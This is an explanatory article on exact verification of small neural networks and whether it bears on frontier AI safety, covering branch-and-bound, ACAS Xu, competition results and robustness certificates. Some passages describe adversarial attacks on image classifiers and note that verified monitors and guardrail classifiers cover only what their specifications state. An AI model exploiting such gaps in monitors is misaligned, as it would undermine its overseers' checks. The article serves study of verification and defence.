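# Does exact verification of small neural networks matter for the safety of advanced AI?

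## What does an exact verifier prove, and why might that bear on AI safety?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a precise statement about its outputs, and tries to prove the statement for every input in some range, which usually contains far too many inputs to test one at a time. Exact verification, also called complete verification, is the strictest form. Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves the statement or returns an input that violates it.

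Neural network verification began with networks that control autonomous systems and later spread to image classifiers and other tasks, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). Most of the networks verified are small, and the statements proved about them are narrow. Researchers disagree about whether any of this work helps with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the proofs establish.

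### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, where each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b). Training sets the numbers in A and b. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It is the only non-linear operation in a ReLU network.

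It can be hard to tell what even a very small network computes. One of Bollig's examples has three ReLUs and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. A second network has the same shape but less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13. It turns (3, 2) into 3.049 and (4, 93) into 92.79, so it seems to approximate the same function. Nobody can see from the weights how far its output is from the larger input in other cases, and a verifier is designed to answer questions like this.

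Someone must first write a specification, the formal statement of what the verifier is to prove. This is usually an input-output property, which holds if every input in region P produces an output in set Q. In symbols, for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)), where f is now the whole network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that both conditions are most commonly linear, for instance a lower and an upper limit on each input. The verifier then searches for a counterexample, an x in P whose output lies outside Q. Papers often report results in logic solvers' terms, which can mislead a newcomer. "SAT" (satisfiable) means that a violation exists, and "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) means that none does, so the property holds.

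A common choice of region is the norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of one reference input. When distance is measured by the largest change in any single coordinate, a ball of radius δ around a photograph contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most δ. A classifier is locally robust at that photograph if it gives every image in the ball the same label. Other properties, called relational, compare the network's outputs on two or more inputs. One example is monotonicity, which requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output.

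Besides its connection to safety, robustness has the practical advantage that it can be defined mathematically. Bollig points out that a correct animal classifier would have to label every picture of a dog as a dog, and that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show dogs would probably not need the network. Local robustness doesn't require such a definition, because it only compares the classifier's output on one input with its outputs on nearby inputs.

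A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property when it holds and finds a counterexample when it does not. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound.

### Proofs and tests

A test runs the network on a finite list of inputs. One bad output refutes a property, but no number of good outputs shows what happens on untested inputs. The same limit applies to red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that red-teaming establishes only "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks ...". A proof covers every input in the region, including those an attacker hasn't thought of yet.

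The proof covers only inputs within the specified region, though, and only the property in the specification. Testing doesn't require stating the property in advance, so an engineer watching a simulated flight may notice a fault that no one had thought to specify. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) treats testing and simulation as crucial for critical systems even though they provide no formal guarantee.

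### A proof by hand

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The property to prove is that y stays below 1.5. This is true because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1, but a verifier must prove it from the weights alone.

The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU produces something between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This bound is valid but too loose to settle whether y stays below 1.5, because the calculation allows both ReLUs to produce 1 at the same time, which would require x to equal 1 and −1 at once.

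If the method stops there and returns "unknown", it is an incomplete verifier. Any proof it produces is valid, but it fails to prove some true properties.

An exact method goes on by splitting the problem at x = 0:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is at most 0, the second ReLU produces 0, and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU produces 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

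The two cases cover every permitted input, and y is below 1.5 in both, so the proof is complete. If the property had been that y stays below 0.9, checking the same two cases would have produced a counterexample. In the first case y = x, so x = 1 gives y = 1.

A better bound can also prove this property without splitting. Linear relaxation, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes as the standard technique of leading verifiers, encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines. When a ReLU's input ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). In the example this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This works because the lines preserve the dependence of both ReLUs on the same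 x, which is lost with intervals. In general, however, a gap remains between the lines and the true function, and across many layers the gaps add up, so splitting becomes necessary again.

### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound combines quickly computed bounds with case splits, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports that most modern neural network verifiers use it. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they settle the question. Otherwise, it picks a ReLU that could still be either active (positive input, passed on unchanged) or inactive (negative input, replaced by zero), creates a subproblem for each case, and computes tighter bounds for both. It closes any subproblem that the bounds settle and splits the others further.

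The procedure must end because a network has finitely many ReLUs. Once a subproblem fixes every ReLU as active or inactive, the network reduces to a single linear formula, and standard methods solve linear problems exactly. But each extra ReLU can double the number of subproblems. N ReLUs allow up to 2^N combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

Good bounds and a good order of splitting both keep the search far below that figure. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) illustrates the effect of order with the network −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The verifier must determine whether the output can be −0.5 or lower. Suppose it splits on the first ReLU. When that ReLU is inactive, x₁ is at most 0, so x₁ − x₂ is also at most 0, the second ReLU is inactive, and the output is 0. One split therefore rules out half of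 the problem. The remaining half contains a point that meets the condition, since the output at (0.3, 0.7) is −0.6. Splitting on the second ReLU first is less helpful, because when it is inactive the first can still be either active or inactive.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Their proof converts any logical formula of a standard type into a ReLU network, so that finding an input that produces a certain output amounts to finding values that make the formula true. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be made true.

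### The founding case: ACAS Xu

*Reluplex*, by Katz and colleagues, focuses on one application, an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

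Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system follows the advisory with the lowest score. Each network also has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The designers made 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

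Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged that these could not show that a network with continuous inputs has no faulty behaviour, because a fault may lie between the simulated points. They wrote down ten properties instead. Property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The formal version replaces these phrases with numerical ranges. For example, "directly ahead" becomes a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and an angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. It also requires both aircraft to be flying at more than about 960 feet per second.

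Reluplex, the verifier Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a classical algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It then corrects the mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if a mismatch remains after five corrections to that ReLU. In practice, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine which case applied to each of the others. Katz and colleagues proved the underlying calculus sound and complete, but their program used rounded floating-point arithmetic for speed, and the proof does not cover the rounding.

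Six of the ten properties give an idea of the results.

| Property, in words | Networks | Outcome | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays under a fixed limit | 45 | Proved on 41; time ran out on 4 | 394,517 s (4.6 days) for the 41 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 28,156 s (7.8 hours) |
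| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 12,475 s (3.5 hours) |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 180,288 s (50 hours) |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample found | 40,102 s (11 hours) |

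The difficulty of verifying a property seems to depend heavily on the size of the region it covers. Property 3 covers a small part of the possible encounters, and checking it took about eleven minutes per network on average. Katz and colleagues could not settle Property 7, which covers every angle and every distance up to 60,760 feet. They attribute this to the large domain and the particular network.

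A verifier can show that a network violates a specification, but people have to judge which of the two to change. For property 8, the verifier found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already hinted at this discrepancy, and the designers planned to remove it by retraining. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and it failed on 35 of the 36 networks. The engineers accepted the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so they concluded that the specification was at fault.

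These proofs concern single decisions. Property 3 constrains what the network outputs at one moment of an encounter. Proving it does not establish that an aircraft following the advice from moment to moment will avoid a collision, because that depends on the network and the aircraft together.

ACAS Xu is now a routine problem for verifiers. In the field's annual competition in 2025, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds for each (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

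### Four routes to advanced AI

A collision-avoidance network chooses among five advisories based on five numbers. A frontier model writes text and code on any subject, and alignment researchers want it to do what its developers and users intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes formal verification as offering a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", which would understandably appeal to people worried about powerful AI. Work on small networks might contribute to AI safety in at least four ways. These rest on different claims, so one may fail while another holds.

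The most ambitious claim is that exact methods, or their descendants, will prove useful properties of the large model itself. The Singapore agenda says that present techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, but that continued work will hopefully lead to sound and practical techniques. For the claim to come true, verifiers would have to handle networks vastly larger than those of ACAS Xu, and someone would have to find a property of a general-purpose model that is precise enough to prove and important enough to justify the effort.

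A more modest proposal is to leave the large model unverified and prove properties of small parts around it. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) notes that all existing verifiers are tractable only for relatively small networks, so it separates a small, verifiable module from a large pretrained model. Kezins and colleagues do something similar for guardrail classifiers, the filters that screen a language model's traffic for harmful content. They verify only the classifier's last step, a simple formula applied to the network's internal activations, and not the many layers before it. Such a filter is one kind of monitor, a small model or classifier that checks a larger model's inputs, outputs or activations. The claim is that some parts are small enough to verify and important enough that a proof about them lowers the risk from the whole system, even though the large model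 supplies their inputs or acts on their outputs.

Proofs might also serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Singapore agenda lists formal verification among the techniques that can support such arguments, and it already has a role in aviation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) matches certification objectives for machine-learning components with a check of a network on every value of a discretised input space. One objective is for the applicant to confirm that verification is complete, and the proposed evidence is the total number of inputs, the time the check took, and a count of zero remaining errors after corrections. The check uses enumeration rather than branch-and-bound, but its role in the safety case is the same. For advanced AI, the claim is that a safety case would have gaps that proofs about networks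 can fill.

The last claim is that small networks are a good place to develop methods that then prove useful elsewhere, such as ways to bound what a network can do, split a hard question into easier ones, and state a property precisely enough that it could be shown to be false. This does not require anyone to verify a deployed AI system. There has already been some progress in this direction. Reluplex handled only ReLUs, whereas Kaulen and colleagues describe a later verifier from a separate line of work, α,β-CROWN, whose bounding methods also support transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues provable guarantees for the automated discovery of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, and its references include both branch-and-bound verifiers and studies of circuits in language models. This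 claim supports exact verification only if the borrowed methods make something possible in the other field that researchers there could not easily have achieved on their own.

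## How far are frontier models from the networks that can be verified?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) provides the clearest public evidence of what verifiers can handle. It has compared tools every year since 2020. Each test problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances are grouped into benchmarks. All the tools run on rented machines of equal cost. The organisers usually cap a benchmark's combined time limits at six hours, so an instance may get twenty minutes or only twenty seconds.

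In VNN-COMP 2025, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues list networks with from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and from 1 input to 1.2 million. Most have fewer than ten million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, either proved the property or found a counterexample in 2,575 of the 2,699 main-track instances (95%). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when it did the same for 3,409 of 3,618 instances (94%) across 30 benchmarks.

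These averages are inflated, because each year 1,080 of the instances came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. The results of α,β-CROWN on eight benchmarks are more informative. Many instances differ between the two years because the benchmarks' proposers generate them from a random seed.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
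|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 153 of 180 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
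| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Some of these fractions understate what the tools can do, because the vision transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a quick bounding method could already verify. Other fractions overstate it. On the benchmark with 1.2 million inputs, α,β-CROWN settled all six instances in both years, but only by finding counterexamples. This is usually easier than proving that none exist, because running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, however large the network.

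### Why parameter counts mislead

α,β-CROWN settled every instance on VGG16, the largest network in the competition, but only about three-fifths of the instances on the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller.

The VGG16 benchmark tests whether changes to a photograph can alter its label. Some instances let only a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 pixel values vary. The transformer instances use tiny pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and every colour value may change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The proposers made the transformers unusually shallow, with two or three layers, because full-sized ones would have been too difficult to verify. The resulting models classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

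Transformers are harder to verify for their size partly because their attention layers apply exponentials and multiply together quantities that both depend on the input. On a ReLU network, branch-and-bound must end after finitely many cases because splitting a ReLU leaves two straight pieces. That argument fails for transformers, since an exponential remains curved however many times its range is split. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in both years, promise completeness only for ReLU networks.

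In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark cannot confirm it because its proposers had excluded nearly all the images with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported "proved" would rarely be caught. ACT also lost points on other benchmarks for ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and it settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances.

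### Where the cost comes from

A ReLU forces a verifier to consider two cases only if its input can be both positive and negative somewhere in the region. Take a unit in the first layer with weights w₁, …, wₙ, whose ReLU receives the value z₀ for the original picture. If each input can change by up to δ, the ReLU can receive anything within

δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

of z₀. It is undecided when z₀ is closer to zero than that.

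Suppose the unit is connected to all 3,072 values of a small picture, and its weights have an average size of 0.05. If every value can change by 1/255, the ReLU's input can move by 0.6 in either direction, which could easily carry it across zero. If only the three colour values of one pixel can change by the same amount, the input moves by at most about 0.0006, and the ReLU almost certainly stays on or stays off. Most ReLUs in a very large network can therefore have a known state when only one pixel changes.

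Only undecided ReLUs add to the number of cases that branch-and-bound may have to search, and k of them produce up to 2^k cases. Thirty undecided ReLUs produce up to about a billion cases, which would take 12 days to search at a thousand cases per second. At that rate, the cases from forty would take up to 35 years.

The number of undecided ReLUs depends on how a network is written as well as on what it computes. The Relusplitter benchmark consists of existing networks rewritten so that their outputs stay exactly the same but decided ReLUs become undecided, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

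Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, all trained with a method meant to make such proofs possible. He allowed 1,000 seconds for each property, and the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 (5%). The timeout rate varied widely between networks of the same design. It was 14.3% for one wide network trained and tested with pixel changes of up to 2/255, but only 1.3% for its counterpart with changes of up to 8/255, even though the verifier had to cover a larger region of inputs for each property. Training for the larger changes probably produced a simpler function. The network trained that way was also much less accurate, labelling 58% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 85% for the other.

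### What worst-case hardness implies

A better algorithm probably cannot avoid the explosion of cases for every network. Verifying ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, as Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, explains. This is the counterpart of the result by Katz and colleagues that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. In plain words, a false property always has a short refutation, namely a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. True properties have no such shortcut in general. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is wrong, some of them have only enormously long proofs, and then not even a perfect guesser could write down a short one. (Wurm also proves that detecting a backdoor trigger can be harder still.)

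The networks behind such results can be small. Like Katz and colleagues, Wurm encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 4n + 2m + 1 units, which takes a true-or-false assignment as input and outputs the number of clauses it satisfies. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses needs only about 12,000 units.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that adding random noise to a network's parameters does not, in general, make exact verification easy. Hard cases therefore can't all be dismissed as networks whose weights happen to line up in exactly the wrong way. This differs from the simplex method, on which Reluplex builds. Simplex can take exponential time on contrived problems, but a little random noise in the numbers makes it fast on average.

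The proof starts with networks that encode logical formulas and adds independent random noise to every weight and bias. Either some assignment satisfies all m clauses of a formula, or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. In the first case the network's highest output is at least m/60 above a fixed threshold, and in the second it is at least m/60 below. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 also moves the output by an amount that grows with m, but the probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). If an exact verifier ran quickly on average after such noise, whatever the original network, it would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. Few complexity theorists believe such a method exists.

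Neither result shows that the networks people actually train are hard to verify. Soltanalian says the theorem makes no claim about typical trained networks, and the competition results also suggest caution in applying it to them. Several tools now routinely settle property 7 of ACAS Xu, which Katz and colleagues could not settle in 2017. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of random logical formulas written as networks, as in the hardness proofs. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 of its instances in both years, although the formulas are small, with at most 100 variables. Worst-case hardness rules out a method that is fast on every network, but it leaves open how far verifiers can get on the networks that matter.

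### The distance to a frontier model

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. It uses about 32 billion of them to produce each token (a word or a piece of one). Its total is about 7,000 times that of VGG16 and 13 million times that of the larger of the vision transformers. The comparison with the transformers is more relevant, because Kimi K2 is a transformer too. It also has 61 layers, compared with two or three in the vision transformers, and errors in a verifier's bounds tend to accumulate from layer to layer.

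Researchers have applied related methods to language models, but with weaker guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a check of whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next-token prediction when the numbers that represent its input change very slightly. The method estimates how far the outputs can move and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at a radius of 0.002, but sampling and attacks showed that some of the certificates were wrong. Raising the factor to 2 removed all the wrong certificates found and lowered the rate to 40%. A search over 450 test cases found no more errors, which is useful evidence for the larger factor but not a proof. GPT-2 is also about 8,000 times smaller than Kimi K2.

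AI may speed up the work on verifiers. Over two months, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had Claude Code write most of Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck combines mostly known techniques and nearly matched α,β-CROWN overall, settling 3,108 instances in the main track to α,β-CROWN's 3,164. On the vision transformers it settled 111 of 200, having much the same difficulty as tools that people had spent years developing. Better ideas for bounding transformers would help more than another implementation of the existing ones, and AI might supply those ideas too. Even so, nothing in the competition results suggests that exact verification of a whole frontier model is close.

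### If verification were free

If an exact verifier could check networks of any size without using any time or compute, what should its owner try to prove about a frontier model?

Some requests would be easy to write down, such as asking whether any 20-token prompt makes the model print a particular password. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^94 such prompts, far more than any red team could try, but the verifier would cover them all. If verification took no effort, it would do the job of red-teaming for every property that people can state formally, and it would find a counterexample whenever one existed. That would be extremely valuable, even if most of the answers were counterexamples.

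In the password example, though, a model that never prints the password might still spell it backwards or encode it, and the proof would not cover this unless the specification did. The problem is worse for a request such as "never help anyone make a biological weapon", because the verifier needs a set of permitted outputs and nobody has a formal definition of text that helps with a weapon. The owner could train a second network to score text for harmfulness, and ask for a proof that the score stays low for every prompt. But that proof would not rule out harmful text to which the second network wrongly gives a low score.

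There are two separate objections to exact verification. The objection from scale is that people can state a useful property, but no verifier can check it on a network as large as a frontier model. Faster verifiers would answer this objection. The objection from specification is that people cannot state the property they care about, which would remain a problem even if verification took no compute.

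safeNLP shows what is left when scale has stopped being a problem. One of its two classifiers recognises questions about whether a chatbot is human, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. A language model first turns each question into a list of numbers. The proposers generate rewordings of a question, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and ask whether the classifier gives the right label throughout the box. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled every instance across the two classifiers, proving 418 and refuting 662. Yet a person may ask the question in words whose numbers fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may correspond to no sentence at all. More computing power would not help with either problem, because the box was only ever a stand-in for all the ways of asking.

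## What does a certificate of robustness around one input establish?

The box in safeNLP is a stand-in for every way of asking one question. Work on images mostly uses a simpler stand-in, the norm ball, and researchers verify local robustness over norm balls more often than any other property. Let F(x) be the label that a classifier gives to input x. The classifier is locally robust at x with radius δ if

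for every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, F(x′) = F(x).

The double bars denote distance, usually the largest change in any single coordinate. A robustness certificate proves this statement for one network, one x and one δ. Some criticisms of these certificates apply to exact verification as a method, while others apply only to the norm ball and would no longer hold if the same verifier proved a different property.

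### What the formula leaves out

A certificate does not establish that the classifier's label is correct, because the correct label of x does not appear in the formula. If a classifier labels a photograph of a dog, and every other input in the ball, as a cat, the certificate is still valid. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which would receive a certificate everywhere but be useless. They add that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, whose radius then reflects how far the image is from one the classifier would label correctly. Researchers with a labelled test set can check whether a certified label is correct, but the operator of a deployed classifier usually doesn't know the right label.

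A certificate can still be useful in deployment. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that tries to certify each input as it arrives and declines to answer if the check fails. (ℓp is a family of distances that includes the largest-change distance.) Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most δ, and the altered image passes the check at radius δ. The original image is then within δ of the altered one, so the classifier gives both the same label and the attack fails. This argument holds as long as the attacker stays within δ, but the label may have been wrong before the attack.

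Many harmless-looking changes fall outside the ball. If the radius is 1/255, changing one colour value by 2/255 leaves the ball. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that for most images it is a large change by any of these distances. A certificate for one distance may also give little protection under another. By a formula from Cullen and colleagues, a certificate for straight-line distance r in d dimensions covers changes to every coordinate only up to r/√d. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values, a straight-line radius of 0.5 becomes about 0.009 per value, or just over 2/255.

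A certificate at one input also provides no guarantee at another. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are unusually similar. Even so, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, report that the two closest test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Balls of radius 0.1 around different test images therefore never touch.

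Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove a more general limit in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. Any classifier that has real-valued inputs and uses at least two labels has points at which it is not locally robust, however small the radius. This is because the label must change at some point on the straight line between two inputs with different labels, and every ball around that point contains inputs with both labels. They conclude that certifying robustness is futile and that competition results declaring networks robust are "necessarily incorrect".

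The theorem is correct, but the conclusion drawn from it is too strong. A certificate at x remains true of x however the classifier behaves at other inputs, and a boundary between "dog" and "cat" may do no harm if the images near it show neither animal. The theorem does rule out inferring robustness at every input from certificates at a sample of them. A classifier can avoid this result only by declining to answer near its boundaries. Izza and Marques-Silva also defend the tools, which can find a minimal set of input features whose values alone guarantee a prediction. This set rigorously explains the prediction, and computing it requires the same kind of search as a robustness proof.

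### How much does one ball cover?

A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, the possible pictures form a cube with 3,072 dimensions and a volume of 1. A ball of radius 1/255 is a smaller cube whose sides are 2/255 long, so it fills at most

(2/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−6468

of the whole. Certifying 10,000 test pictures would raise the covered fraction to about 10^−6464.

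Volume is a poor measure of how useful a certificate is. Nearly all of the cube consists of pictures that look like television static, which no camera would produce. Even a ball with a radius of 1/4, large enough to turn black into dark grey and white into light grey at the same time, fills only about 10^−925 of the cube, mostly because the cube has so many dimensions. The smaller ball still contains 3^3072 digital pictures, or more than 10^1465, because each colour value can stay the same or move one step up or down. Testing could never get through a noticeable share of them.

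Measuring errors by volume can also make a network look safer than it is. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, describes a simple attack that moves every pixel by a fixed small amount in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error. The pictures this attack produces have a total volume of zero, yet most undefended networks get them wrong. A network could therefore be right on almost the whole cube by volume and still fail whenever someone used this attack. Goodfellow's co-authors thought that a classifier with a larger volume of errors should, if anything, be easier to attack. His view seems more convincing, because attackers don't choose pictures at random from the cube.

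A better measure would weight inputs by how likely the system is to receive them. Mangal and colleagues recommend verified robust accuracy, the share of held-out test inputs that the network labels correctly and that a verifier certifies at radius δ. They prove that the network's expected accuracy under any attack within δ is at least its verified robust accuracy on the distribution that the inputs come from. They assume that inputs with different true labels are at least 2δ apart and that the true label never changes within δ of an input.

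A test set gives only an estimate of this figure, but standard statistics can bound the error. If a network scores 80% on 10,000 randomly drawn test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true figure is at least 78.8%. So certificates at sampled inputs can support a claim about unsampled inputs, if they come from the same distribution. Izza and Marques-Silva object that developers infer this distribution from a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, and that unlikely inputs are still possible. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to ordinary test accuracy.

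The competition results do not measure verified robust accuracy, because they count counterexamples as successes and leave out some of the easiest pictures.

### Does the measure need an exact verifier?

An incomplete verifier can also produce a verified robust accuracy, but inputs for which it returns "unknown" are counted as not verified, so the result is a valid lower bound that may be far below the network's true robust accuracy. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen therefore prefer complete verification, especially for comparing two networks, because the one that looks less robust may only have outputs that are harder for the verifier to bound.

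They also argue for verifying many balls together, because designers rarely care about a single ball and want to know about all the "relevant" ones. Nobody has a formal description of that set, so designers use the balls around the inputs in a test set instead. BaVerLy, the tool that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built, starts by analysing each ball separately through the first layers of the network. It then merges balls that the network has processed in similar ways and tries to verify them together. If this succeeds, every ball in the group is robust. Otherwise, BaVerLy analyses one suspicious ball separately and carries on with the rest. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the balls one at a time. In the best case it cut 24 hours to 6. Verifying groups makes it faster to estimate robustness from a test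 set, but balls outside that set remain uncertified.

Mangal and colleagues doubt that exact methods are the right tool for certifying robustness, and this criticism does apply to the methods themselves. They report that in 2021 the best tools for verifying finished networks could need up to five minutes per image to settle 80% of cases on a small network, which is far too slow for a system that checks every input as it arrives. They would rather train networks so that a fast incomplete method can certify them, and they note that networks trained this way reach higher verified robust accuracy.

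Such training also helps exact verifiers. α,β-CROWN settled nearly all the properties of Konstantin Kaulen's six networks when given a generous time limit. Exact verification therefore looks practical for evaluating a small network before release, but much less practical for checking inputs in real time.

### Attackers who ignore the ball

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes to an input, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

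Papers on robustness often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also fall over by themselves, so the cars' designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

The simplest attack they describe is to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they increase the error rate on ordinary inputs. For example, Kaulen's network trained for changes of up to 8/255 was much less accurate on ordinary pictures than its counterpart trained for 2/255. An attacker who submits only unaltered photographs would therefore do much better against the network with the stronger robustness training.

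Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence on MNIST at the time, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. Their first attack changed only background pixels some distance from the digit's strokes, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Their second attack drew a single line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the network's weights and found an error after a median of about six attempts. The digits were still easy to read. A proof of robustness at radius 0.3 would not have ruled out these errors, because the altered images were well outside that radius.

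This is a strong criticism of the norm ball as a model of attackers, but a much weaker one of exact verification, because verifiers can work with other regions. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers already handle rotations by letting the angle vary within limits, so that the ball contains angles instead of pixel values. A line across a digit also has only a few parameters, so someone could try to verify a network against every such line. But the attacker could then draw a circle. Each new specification covers one more family of changes, and a verifier cannot list all the families that people will think of.

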